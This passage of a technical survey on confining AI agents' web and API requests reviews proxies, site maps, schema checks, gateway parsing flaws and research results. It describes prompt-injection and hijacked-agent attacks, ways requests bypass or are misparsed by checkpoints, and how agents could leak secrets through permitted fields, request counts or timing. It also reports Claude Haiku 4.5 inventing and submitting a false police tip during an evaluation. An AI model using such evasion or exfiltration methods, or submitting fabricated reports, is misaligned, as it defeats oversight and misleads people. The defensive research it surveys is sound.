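Meng and colleagues expect each website's developers to write its map and host it on the site, though this is still a hope. They compare the effort to writing API documentation, and argue that developers have a reason to do it because they want to protect their users. For their own experiment, they wrote a map of 51 GitLab operations by hand, using the routes in its open-source code. Whoever maintains a map has to update it when the site changes.

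ceLLMate refuses requests to sites unrelated to the task. If the map of an approved site is incomplete, however, ceLLMate "falls back to the status quo", which suggests that an unmapped request goes through as it would without the sandbox. Meng and colleagues argue that this adds no new risk. But it turns a missing entry into the kind of forgotten prohibition that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. For the coding agent, with its modest number of operations, refusing every unmapped request seems better, even if the work sometimes stops until someone adds an entry.

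A website that hosts its own map can change the map after the user has approved it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with COBRA, a defence that uses a modified version of ceLLMate's proxy. COBRA ties each approval to a cryptographic hash of the map, so any change requires a new approval. Without an approved map, COBRA can only restrict which hosts the agent contacts. The researchers also wrote a crawler that drafts maps for sites that don't publish one.

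Another proposal for a file written by the website gives much weaker protection. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes `agent-permissions.json`, whose rules refer to parts of a page. A site could forbid agents to click certain elements, require human approval before they follow links, or limit them to ten posts an hour. The file is modelled on `robots.txt`, which tells search engines what they may crawl, and it likewise depends on voluntary compliance. That may suit a site that wants to cooperate with well-behaved agents, but it doesn't confine an agent that follows injected instructions, and there is no reason for a test script to read the file.

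### ceLLMate's tests

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement with two GitLab tasks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents. The agent had to comment on an issue in one task and upvote it in the other. WASP's own injections succeeded less than 17% of the time in the researchers' replication, so they wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12, which included attempts to delete projects, steal access tokens and give an attacker access to the account.

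Every script needed an operation outside the selected policies, which allowed only reading and writing issues. The test shows that ceLLMate enforces its policies even when the agent is fully hijacked, but it doesn't measure how often a map has gaps. The researchers left out the benchmark's Reddit attacks because those are ordinary comments with harmful content, and a policy that permits comments allows them. ceLLMate also doesn't cover WebSockets, a protocol that many sites use for live updates.

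ceLLMate added a modest delay. Eleven page navigations took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with a map of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with a map of 300, an increase of 7.25% to 15%. GitLab documents about 190 API operations, so the increase with a full map would probably fall in the middle of that range. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

### Giving the agent functions instead of requests

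ceLLMate checks requests after the agent's actions have produced them. A designer can also take away the agent's ability to write requests at all. In *AgenticOS*, code in the agent's environment has no general network functions. Before it starts, the agent must submit a manifest that lists the domains, path prefixes, methods, data types and request rates it needs. The system then builds only the functions that the manifest covers, such as `FetchJSON`, `UploadArtifact` or `SendMessage`. If the manifest declares no network access, there is no network function to call.

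A gateway outside the agent's environment turns each authorised call into an HTTP request and adds the credential. In the Cowork case, this would have prevented the agent from using the attacker's key, as long as none of the function's fields accepted a credential. The gateway can also pad messages to a fixed size and delay them, because an agent could otherwise signal information through their length or timing.

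*AgenticOS* is a proposal. It reports no implementation or measurements, and it acknowledges that the extra layers would slow each call. Ordinary software also couldn't run unmodified beside the agent, which would be a serious obstacle for the coding agent, whose job includes running other people's tests. The design includes a `RunUnitTest` function that runs tests on the system's side, but someone would have to make it work with the shop's test suite.

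### A ceiling set by the data owner

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* describes out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE), in which a proxy uses connectors to translate each API call into an operation on a resource, with named records and fields. Two policies then apply to the operation. The data owner's policy limits what any agent may do, and a second policy can restrict a particular agent further.

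Suppose an agent has to summarise the issues in one project in Jira, a tool for tracking work, but its credential can read many projects. The owner's policy might allow two projects and hide private notes. The agent's policy could further restrict access to one project, but could not make the notes visible.

The proxy guarantees this by allowing only what both policies allow. If the owner allows the fields F<sub>S</sub> and the agent's policy allows F<sub>A</sub>, the agent receives only F<sub>S</sub> ∩ F<sub>A</sub>. If the policies cap the number of records at n<sub>S</sub> and n<sub>A</sub>, the lower cap applies. Each policy can permit a call, hold it for an outside decision or deny it, and the proxy applies the stricter outcome. An intersection is never larger than either set, and a minimum never exceeds either number, so adding a rule for the agent can't widen its access. The paper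 proves this for the whole policy, assuming that every call passes through the proxy and that the platform identifies the agent correctly, but the proof doesn't establish that the owner chose the right limits.

The paper tests OBPE on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a system for handling support requests. The 3,621 trials covered four models and several configurations. In the main comparison, every agent's prompt included six data-handling rules, and some agents also worked through the proxy. A trial counted as a security failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change reached the service.

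| | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task completed | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The proxy reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), with each group of similar tasks weighted equally. Prompt rules alone mainly changed the agents' final answers. Exact disclosures in those answers fell from 27.5% without rules to 3.7% with them, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without rules.

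Some of the fall in completed tasks was to be expected, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the proxy was supposed to deny or hold. Agents using the proxy completed 71.7% of the trials in which it was supposed to trim the data, and 90.0% of those in which it should have changed nothing. However, only five tasks should have needed no changes, which is too few to estimate how much ordinary work OBPE would disrupt. A language model also judged which tasks were completed, although a second judge found the same pattern.

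OBPE also edits the service's responses, which request validation leaves alone, and this accounted for much of the protection. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, rules on calls, queries and whole records alone prevented security failures in 46.7% of trials. Also removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and restricting which ones the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns such as passwords in free text raised it to 100%.

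In four answers, the agent still revealed a protected email address by guessing it correctly from a person's name and the usual format of the company's addresses. The released version can hold a call for approval but can't resume it afterwards. The tests didn't cover limits on a series of calls.

### Choosing the operations before reading the site

OBPE still lets the model decide what to do after each response, whereas in Baya the model plans the whole task before it sees any content from the live site. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, first built an API for each test website by hand, combining the site's own API with scripted browser actions for everything that API lacked. This was a lot of work, since the forum site in their test had only 16 API operations, enough for about a third of its tasks. The finished API specifies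 each operation's inputs, result, effects on the site, conditions for use and possible errors.

Given a task, a model writes a Python program that calls these operations, and tests it on simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program on the live site. If the run fails, the model receives an error message that must not contain content from the site, and it can revise the program up to three times. A program may call a language model to interpret text, but that model has no tools. Only 11 of 627 programs made such a call.

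An injected instruction therefore can't add an operation to the program. It can still affect a value or which existing branch runs, for example so that the agent buys the wrong product. Chow and colleagues don't address this problem, but COBRA does by attaching limits to each branch. In Zingrillo and colleagues' benchmark, none of 199 attack runs succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. When the researchers switched off whichever protection each attack targeted, 174 of the runs succeeded. They designed the attacks around COBRA's protections, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often.

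Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, averaged over three models. An agent that chose one step at a time completed 66.7% with the same API and a browser, and 55.1% with a browser alone. Restricting an agent therefore need not make it less useful, perhaps because a few well-described operations are easier to use than a web page. But on a shop's administration site, the step-by-step agent with the API did better than Baya with two of the three models. Baya also took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for that agent. These figures exclude the work of building the APIs.

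In the security test, none of 84 injection attacks influenced Baya's actions with any of the three models. The step-by-step agents took some action towards the attacker's goal in 16.2% of cases with the API and 25.5% without it. But the attacks reached their final goal in only one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and site, and succeeded there 5.6% of the time. Because so few attacks were completed, Baya's design is a stronger argument for using it than this comparison is.

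Baya can't handle tasks where the site's content determines what to do next, such as carrying out whatever requests arrive by email. Finding a bug is similar, because the coding agent chooses which file to open based on what it has just read. A program written in advance would be better suited to the last step, submitting the finished change for review.

### What narrower interfaces cost

These designs assume that an agent with fewer and narrower operations can do less harm. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this from the perspective of a web service that gives agents access. They collected 44 known security flaws from 12 families of web applications and checked how many a malicious user could still exploit by instructing an agent. The study doesn't cover prompt injection, because the attacker is the agent's own user.

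The researchers first confirmed that each flaw worked through the application's ordinary interface. Separately, designers who hadn't seen the flaws built three interfaces for agents from legitimate workflows:

- The endpoint interface has one tool for each documented API operation, with its original parameters.
- The workflow interface has one tool for each business task, with a limited set of arguments.
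- The query interface has a single tool that accepts a request in ordinary language. A model on the server matches it to a permitted operation and fills in typed fields.

A script and then an agent attempted each attack through these interfaces. The agent had five tries at each version of an attack. Yang, Hu and colleagues checked the effects on the application itself instead of relying on the agent's account. They also measured how many of 50 legitimate workflows each interface supported and how often the agent completed them. The results for Claude Code were:

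| Interface | Flaws still exploitable | Workflows supported | Attempts at legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 89% |
| Workflow | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 82% |
| Query | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 41% |

The workflow interface stopped two more attacks than the endpoint interface but supported four fewer legitimate workflows. The query interface was much safer than either, but it supported only half as many workflows as the endpoint interface. The agent completed about 89% of attempts at the workflows it did support, compared with 97% or 98% for the other two interfaces. Few services would accept that tradeoff if their customers depended on the missing functions.

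In the overall figures, the query interface may have stopped attacks only by removing functions, so the researchers also compared the three interfaces on the 21 workflows that all of them supported, which correspond to 17 of the flaws. The endpoint interface left 16 of the 17 flaws exploitable, the workflow interface 15 and the query interface 9. Eight attacks failed through the query interface, six because the harmful value was lost when the server filled in the typed fields and two because of failures by the agent. This supports limiting the values that an operation accepts, as the schema for the coding agent does, although 17 cases are not many and another server-side model might have passed more of the harmful values through.

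The choice of agent made little difference. With the workflow interface, between 38 and 40 flaws remained exploitable across Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build. The two extra attacks that failed with Grok Build did so because it made faulty calls or abandoned them, and similar errors also interrupted its legitimate work. None of the three agents stopped an attack by refusing it. In one case, Claude Code supplied two steps that the attacker had left out.

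The study gives only limited support to the claim that narrower interfaces are safer without giving up too much usefulness. It also tests a harder case than the coding agent's, because Yang, Hu and colleagues deliberately added no security rules to their interfaces, which had to serve the needs of many users. A company that knows its agent's task can remove far more operations without losing anything useful. The coding agent never needs to delete a branch to submit a bug fix, so blocking that operation doesn't interfere with its work. An operator who can't predict the task must either leave operations open or turn away some legitimate work.

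Even a well-chosen list of operations leaves some checks to the service. The workflow interface left 14 of 15 flaws in authorisation and business rules exploitable, because attacks on these flaws use requests that are valid in form. For example, an agent that may retrieve orders can still request another customer's order, so the service has to check on every request whether the agent's user may see that order.

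## When the checkpoint misses, misreads or outlives a request

The coding agent's schema and list of operations can be correct and still fail to confine it. They have no effect on a call that bypasses the proxy, and they don't help if the code-hosting site interprets a request differently from the proxy. They can also go out of date, because the same request may do something else once the software behind it changes.

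### Calls that take another route

Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit page fetches. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools, run with the user's full access. Similarly, GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot agent covers processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, but not MCP servers or configured setup steps. If the coding agent reached the code-hosting site through an MCP server, a request to delete a branch might never pass through the proxy.

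Vendors sometimes have good reasons to run tools outside the agent's virtual machine. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of it because they were harder to audit inside and their dependencies broke when the machine updated. Some also had to work with local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs, and leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

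*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures how much different controls miss. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tool calls over HTTP, calls to a local tool server, direct network connections and scheduled jobs. It defines eight designs, one with no control and seven that differ in where the control is placed and what traffic the operator routes through it.

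The method first analyzes a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent program, without a model, so that every run does the same things. Seven of the actions are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start processes, open network connections or access credentials directly. A separate sensor in the operating system's kernel records what happens. Comparing this record with the control's own log shows whether the control checked an action, something else blocked it, or it took effect unchecked. Before each run, the control has to refuse a forbidden action and log the refusal, because a control that hadn't finished starting would otherwise look like one with gaps.

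| Design | Tool calls over HTTP | Calls to local tool servers | Direct network connections | Direct file, process and credential actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | checked | missed | missed | missed |
| Gateway, direct connections blocked | checked | missed | blocked | missed |
| The same, with local tool servers behind the gateway | checked | checked | blocked | missed |
| Control inside the agent's software | checked | checked | missed | missed |
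| Control in the kernel | missed | missed | one missed | checked |

Adding a gateway in front of a control inside the agent's software gave the operator more detail about some tool calls but covered no additional actions. A control in the kernel could in principle observe almost every path, but ActPlane, the product tested, missed all seven tool calls because it didn't monitor the channels they used. Kernel controls also detect only low-level events, such as the opening of a file, and can't link them to the tool calls that caused them.

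The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the findings about the other 11 come from analysis. An action counted as "checked" if it passed through the control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

A company that only wants to control API calls can put the agent's software, hooks and local tool servers in one environment whose only exit is the egress proxy, without checking every file the agent writes. The proxy would still miss calls to a local tool server, but any request that server sent out would have to pass through it. Remote tool servers and provider-hosted tools would remain outside the environment. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but an operator could do so by sending a harmless but forbidden request from a hook, a tool server and a background job, and checking that the proxy refuses and logs all three.

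### Two readings of one request

The proxy and the service each parse the bytes of a request into a method, a path and named fields. If they parse the same bytes differently, the proxy may approve one request while the service carries out another.

*HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the HTTP standard is complex and in parts ambiguous, so even servers without bugs can process identical requests differently. They may differ on where the path ends, which host the request is for, or how long the body is. A difference in body length is especially serious for a proxy, because the service may find a second request in what the proxy treated as the body of the first.

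JSON has a similar problem with repeated field names. A reader pointed out in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) that names in an object should be unique under one of the two parallel JSON standards, but the other doesn't require this. Many parsers keep only the last value, and others report an error. If a proposal contained two values for `base`, the proxy might check one and the code-hosting site might use the other. The schema can't prevent this if the parser discards one of the values before the schema is applied.

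A gateway that translates between protocols can itself create a disagreement. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) cites the classic example of command injection, in which an application treats input as plain text but a later program interprets it as commands. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes a related flaw in four gateways, including agentgateway and LiteLLM. They turned an agent's tool calls into HTTP requests, but the value of one argument could alter other parts of the request, such as its path or headers. Since version 0.12.0, agentgateway has encoded path and query values so that they stay in their intended fields. It also accepts only headers that the service's schema declares and doesn't let arguments replace protected ones.

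Guan's August 2026 study also found that when a request body exceeded agentgateway's size limit for inspection, the policy received only the beginning, with no sign that anything was missing, and the gateway forwarded the whole body. A rule that looked for forbidden content would have missed anything after the cut. Version 1.4.0 makes the body available to a rule only if all of it fits within the limit. A separate field holds the beginning for rules that need nothing more, such as one that checks the file type.

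The other mismatch involved sessions, which let a client continue an earlier exchange with a tool server. Agentgateway could choose a policy based on the current request but reuse a connection from a session with a different server, so it could apply a permissive policy to calls to a sensitive service. The project rated this flaw high severity. The gateway now records which group of servers each session belongs to and rejects requests that don't match. The MCP version of 28 July 2026 has no protocol sessions, which removes this problem but not the problems with translation and partly read bodies.

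### Forwarding only what the proxy parsed

The general remedy is to make sure that the service receives exactly what the proxy checked:

1. Read the whole request up to a fixed size, and refuse anything larger.
2. Parse it once with a strict parser, and refuse anything that permits two readings, such as conflicting lengths or repeated field names.
3. Apply every rule to the parsed values.
4. Build a new request from those values and send only that.

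The proxy would parse the coding agent's proposal into one title, one `head` and one `base`, then write those into a new JSON body. The code-hosting site would never receive the agent's original bytes, so its parser would be much less likely to interpret the request differently from the proxy's.

A checkpoint that rebuilds requests has to refuse ambiguous ones first. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a flaw in Envoy AI Gateway, which rebuilt messages using a parser that ignored capitalization in field names, even though the protocol treats it as significant. When two fields had names that differed only in capitalization, the gateway could pick the wrong one and write its value into a new, unambiguous message. That message would then call a different tool from the one an earlier checkpoint had approved.

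*WAFFLED* (2025) presents a safer design for web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites. So far, its normaliser handles only multipart form data, a format browsers use for uploads. The researchers generated its parser from the grammar in the internet standards, and it rejects any request that doesn't comply. They built the normaliser to show that strict parsing would prevent all the bypasses they had found.

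Strict parsing is also becoming easier to adopt. Applied Go's *New And Improved Formula! (JSON v2 in Go 1.25)* explains that the programming language Go has a new JSON package, which by default rejects repeated names and matches names exactly. Developers don't have to switch to it, according to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, so an operator still needs to check which parser a proxy uses.

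Reading the whole request takes time and memory. Topcuoglu and colleagues estimate that each server that waits for a complete request roughly doubles the transfer delay, which matters more for large uploads than for a few fields of JSON. The size limit also has to suit the traffic. Agentgateway's *Buffering* lists a default limit of 2 MiB for ordinary requests but 32 MiB for those to language models, because a single long prompt can exceed the lower limit. If the client signs the exact bytes of a request, rebuilding the request usually invalidates the signature, so the proxy needs the signing key to sign it again.

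Servers can interpret even a clean request differently. From the path alone, a proxy often can't tell whether the last part names a page or supplies a parameter. To catch such differences, Topcuoglu and colleagues have each server attach a record of how it read the URL, host and length. The next server compares this record with its own reading and closes the connection if they differ. The researchers built versions for Apache, NGINX, HAProxy, Varnish and Cloudflare. The method suits a company that runs the servers at both ends, but the company can't make an outside code-hosting site take part. For the coding agent, exact paths taken from the site's documentation are a more practical precaution.

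### When an update widens a tool's authority

The company owns the schema for the model API, so a new API feature stays blocked until someone permits it. With MCP clients, the server usually publishes the schema for each tool and may change it after the user approves the tool.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected every other field. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. Every old call remained valid, but a company's rule about permitted commands, written for one interpreter, might not be safe with another.

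A backward-compatible schema update can still add authority. Let C(S) be the set of calls that schema S accepts, and V(S) the set of values those calls can give to the arguments that carry authority, such as a destination or a target project. An update from S to S′ is backward compatible if C(S) ⊆ C(S′), meaning that the new schema accepts every call the old one did. It adds no authority if V(S′) ⊆ V(S), where an absent argument counts as a value. Under the old schema, `shell` could only be absent, but the new one also allows any string, so V has grown.

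SchemaCaps applies this test in a proxy between the agent and the server. When a tool's schema changes, the proxy compares it with the approved one. If the new schema lets an argument take more values, adds an argument where the old schema allowed none, changes a default, or starts accepting undeclared fields, the proxy suspends the tool and asks the user. It also asks when it can't decide. Otherwise it adopts the new schema without asking, even if some old calls no longer work. While a tool is suspended, the proxy hides it from the model and refuses calls to it. By default, the proxy treats every argument as carrying authority, so a server can't avoid a question by giving a dangerous field a harmless name.

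The researchers tried the rule on 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages, published over 21 months. They found 580 backward-compatible schema changes, of which 412 let some argument or undeclared field take new values, including harmless arguments such as page limits. They confirmed that at least 76 changes added or widened authority. Most of these probably come from a few packages, since two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that an automatic labeller had flagged. The packages and releases weren't a random sample, so the results show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

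| When the client asks for approval again | Questions about existing tools | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to its input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| A change that could break old calls | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |

Users therefore get about as many questions from SchemaCaps as from a compatibility check, but the questions concern changes that matter more for security. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that 645 questions could still lead users to approve without reading. They also surveyed eight MCP products and could determine the behaviour of six. None of those six asked for new approval when a schema widened.

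The proxy added 0.47 milliseconds per call with a policy in place. Deciding whether to accept a changed schema took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 10.5 seconds, but happens only once per change. In staged attacks, the default rule blocked every widening visible in a schema. A script stood in for the hijacked agent, so these trials tested the proxy's decisions, not how often a model would exploit a wider schema.

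### When the schema stays the same

SchemaCaps can't detect a tool that changes its behaviour without changing its schema. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, show that ordinary releases can change what a call does in this way while it waits for approval. If a request to create a repository doesn't mention privacy, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server creates a private repository, while version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If the operator returns to 1.3.0 while the request is waiting, the approved request will create a public repository.

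One remedy is to record which version of the server a call was written for and, optionally, one approved successor. The call may run on the successor only if the original version has been retired and an analysis of the source code shows that this particular call would have an acceptable effect. In a test with six waiting calls, three asked explicitly for a private repository and three left the setting out. The system completed the three explicit calls and blocked the others. Requiring the original version blocked all six, while allowing every call on the older release produced three requests for public repositories.

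The same experiments suggest a simpler precaution of requiring every request to state important settings instead of relying on defaults. An explicit request for privacy had the same meaning in both versions. The coding agent's schema already requires `base`, and a schema for creating repositories could require `private` to be `true`. This doesn't help when the software changes how it handles the same explicit values. One release of DBHub, a database tool, let a call change data despite read-only mode, while a later release rejected the identical call.

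Checking behaviour directly can reveal some of these changes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, then repeats a secret selection of those inputs before the agent uses the tool. The paper also reports monitoring 59 tools from 16 published servers for eleven weeks. Seven changed their responses under a fixed version number, so pinning a version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. In a test with an agent, checking responses reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 to 9 out of 16. The check always passed two altered tools because none of the test inputs triggered their changes. It also can't detect a tool that returns the right response while secretly copying data elsewhere, and it seems poorly suited to tools that delete or publish things.

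A tool may move to a different host. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry. Just over half had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so without changing their identifiers. Many of those changes may be harmless, since the count includes rewritten descriptions. But 370 servers (4.2%) had redirected their remote endpoint to another host under the same registry name. The registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so the study couldn't measure changes to the tools themselves. An allowlist of exact hostnames would at least stop the agent from following a server to an unapproved host.

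### The proxy as a weak point

A proxy that parses requests is also new code for attackers to target. Across Anthropic's products, the standard isolation tools held but the company's custom allowlist proxy failed, and it advises others to "be wary of custom components." That failure, in Cowork, is weak evidence against parsing, because the proxy checked only destinations and Anthropic fixed it with another custom proxy.

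The flaws in MCP gateways are better evidence. Envoy AI Gateway and agentgateway both had them, and GCVE's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) describes another in Kuadrant's MCP gateway, which let a request reach the servers behind the gateway without passing the authorisation filter.

Leaving out unnecessary functions reduces this risk. The coding agent's proxy doesn't need to translate between protocols, resume tool sessions or make decisions on partly read bodies, and those functions caused all three of agentgateway's mismatches. For parsing, a maintained library with strict defaults is usually safer than new code, but it still needs testing. Ameur and colleagues compared their rule with exact answers on 600 generated schema changes and found that an earlier version of the rule had silently accepted 27 of the 330 that added authority. The standard schema-comparison library they used also wrongly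 returned yes for 37 of 314 pairs. They corrected the rule and added safeguards around the library, after which neither test found further errors of this kind.

The proxy should also refuse any request it can't finish checking. Envoy Gateway's *Request Buffering* shows the gateway rejecting a body over the size limit with an error. In agentgateway, the outcome depends on how the operator writes the rule. A rule that refers to an oversized body fails to evaluate, according to agentgateway's *CEL expressions*. According to Guan, a `Deny` rule that fails this way doesn't block the request, so the operator should use `Allow` or `Require` where a failed check must stop the request.

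A separate firewall should still limit which hosts the agent and the proxy can connect to. If the proxy's parser makes a mistake, a forbidden request can then reach only an approved host, where a credential with narrow permissions may stop it. The firewall doesn't protect the keys and private data inside a compromised proxy, so it makes sense to decrypt only the connections whose contents need rules, such as those to the code-hosting site.

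## What a valid request can still carry or do

Suppose the coding agent's proposal passes every check described so far. It goes through the proxy with the company's credential, it fits the schema, and the proxy and the code-hosting site interpret it the same way. Its title can still contain a database password, because the schema allows any string of up to 120 characters. The proposal can also submit the wrong branch, because any branch name of up to 60 characters is valid.

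### How much data fits in a permitted field

Leaking data through a valid request is an instance of the confinement problem, which Butler Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to ensure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the owner still receives a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson thought that restricting the bill's format could reduce the leak to between a few bits and a few dozen, but that eliminating it would be much harder. He also described channels that weren't designed for communication. For example, a program can send a signal by varying how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can read it from changes in the machine's speed.

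A schema restricts a request in the same way, and the size of the remaining leak is easy to calculate. If a field has k permitted values and the agent can freely choose any of them, the field carries log<sub>2</sub> k bits. The bits from independent fields add up. Suppose an agent books meeting rooms through a form with three menus of eight options each and a date in the coming year. One booking can carry:

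3 × log<sub>2</sub> 8 + log<sub>2</sub> 365 ≈ 9 + 8.5 = 17.5 bits

Encryption keys are often 256 bits long. At 17.5 bits per booking, the agent would need 15 bookings to leak one key. If the form also has a notes field for 4,000 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols, every character carries 6 bits and the field carries 24,000 bits, so a single booking could hold 93 keys.

The same calculation applies to the coding agent's proposal:

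| Field | Permitted values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| `base` | only `main` | 0 bits |
| `head` | 60 characters from 64 symbols | 360 bits |
| `title` | 120 characters from 64 symbols | 720 bits |
| `title` | 120 characters of any kind | about 2,400 bits |

The last row is closest to the schema as written. A JSON string can contain any of more than a million Unicode characters, and `maxLength` limits only how many the string contains. An operator can add a `pattern` to restrict the title to ordinary letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

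Removing the free text makes a much bigger difference. If every title has to be "Fix for ticket" followed by the number of one of 50 open tickets, the title carries less than 6 bits. The operator could also assign the agent a single branch for each task, so that `head` carries no information. The less free text validation permits, the less a request can carry. This works well for booking rooms but less well for the coding agent, whose bug fix is itself free text and may run to thousands of characters. For the fix, the operator has to rely on controlling who can read it. If it contains a password, the company's own developers can see it in a private repository, and anyone can see it in a public one.

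A valid request can also carry information outside its field values. An optional field adds one more possibility, since the agent can leave it out. Three fields can appear in six orders, which can encode another 2.6 bits, and the spaces between them can carry more. A proxy that builds a new request from the parsed values removes the differences in order and spacing, but it doesn't hide how many requests the agent sends or when it sends them.

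### Limiting the number of requests

Even if each request can carry only a little data, an agent can leak a lot by sending many of them, so the operator also needs to limit the number of requests. A daily limit only slows a leak, while a limit for the whole task caps it at the capacity of one request multiplied by the number of requests allowed.

Setting that limit just below 15 bookings would not protect the key, because 14 bookings can carry about 245 of its 256 bits, leaving an attacker only about 1,800 possibilities to try. Five bookings can carry about 88 bits, and the remaining 168 are far too many to guess. The limit should therefore be well below the number of requests needed to send the whole secret, and how far below depends on how much of the secret must stay hidden.

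Limiting the number of requests protects long random keys better than short secrets. A four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits of information, which fits in one booking. Whether the company is about to be sold is a single bit, which the agent could reveal by choosing one room instead of another. Any useful limit has to allow at least one booking, so it can't prevent such leaks.

### Valid calls with harmful effects

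Requests can also do harm without leaking anything. Suppose a customer-service agent has to refund order 1041 but refunds order 1014 instead. Both numbers are valid, and the company's account is allowed to refund either order. A fixed rule can prevent this mistake if the operator knows the order number in advance and permits only that value. Such a rule is much harder to write when the agent has to find the order itself, for example from a customer's description of what they bought.

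An agent can also send valid data to someone who shouldn't have it. Tran and colleagues give the example of an agent that shares details from a user's calendar with an outside booking service while arranging a meeting. The service needs the user's free times, but probably not the fact that one of the appointments is with a doctor. Tran and colleagues propose giving the agent a permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose of the transfer. A proxy can check the destination exactly. It can check the type of data if that has its own field, but a medical detail in a free-text field looks like any other text. The purpose usually doesn't appear in the request.

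A series of calls can do harm even if each call is acceptable alone. For example, a coding agent may need to read a confidential security report and have permission to comment on public issues. If it reads the report and then describes the flaw in a public comment, neither request breaks a rule about methods, paths or fields.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A real case of a well-formed but harmful request became public in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

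Claude filled in the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description" and named a street mentioned on the page. The page contained no description of the perpetrator, and Claude had seen nobody. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it.

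The form existed to collect free text about the case, so no schema for it could have blocked the false tip without also blocking genuine ones. The capacity calculation doesn't help either, because the harm came from a false statement, not from private data.

Other fixed rules might have stopped it. An allowlist of hosts that left out the police site would have worked, but the test depended on visiting pages that nobody had chosen in advance. Blocking `.gov` addresses would have failed because the site was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Permitting only read methods looks like the best candidate, since forms of this kind normally send their contents with `POST`. But that rule would also have prevented Claude from practising any other task that required such a form, making the tests less useful. Practice copies of websites would avoid that problem because Claude could submit forms that didn't reach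 anyone.

Anthropic had put some rules in Claude's instructions but had not enforced them at a checkpoint. They prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions," so this was another case of a forgotten prohibition. Enforcing the same list at a proxy would not have helped, because the tip didn't clearly break any rule on it. An instruction to read pages and submit nothing would have covered the case, and the read-only rule would have enforced it even if Claude had ignored the instruction.

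Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is destination control with an empty allowlist, a reasonable temporary measure for tests but unworkable for an agent that needs outside services. The company also said it was changing Claude's training to make further misbehaviour less likely. It says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. In this case, that was partly due to the police site's spam filter, and nothing on Anthropic's side had stopped the tip.

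### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Fixed rules can block some harmful sequences of requests if the checkpoint keeps a record of what the agent did before. Rules that use this record are called stateful. One example is a limit on bookings, where the checkpoint allows or refuses each request based on how many came before it.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, use stateful rules to follow sensitive data from file to file. In their example, an agent may read an inventory of the company's servers but must not send it to an outside site. It may upload status reports to the same site. The agent proposes three commands:

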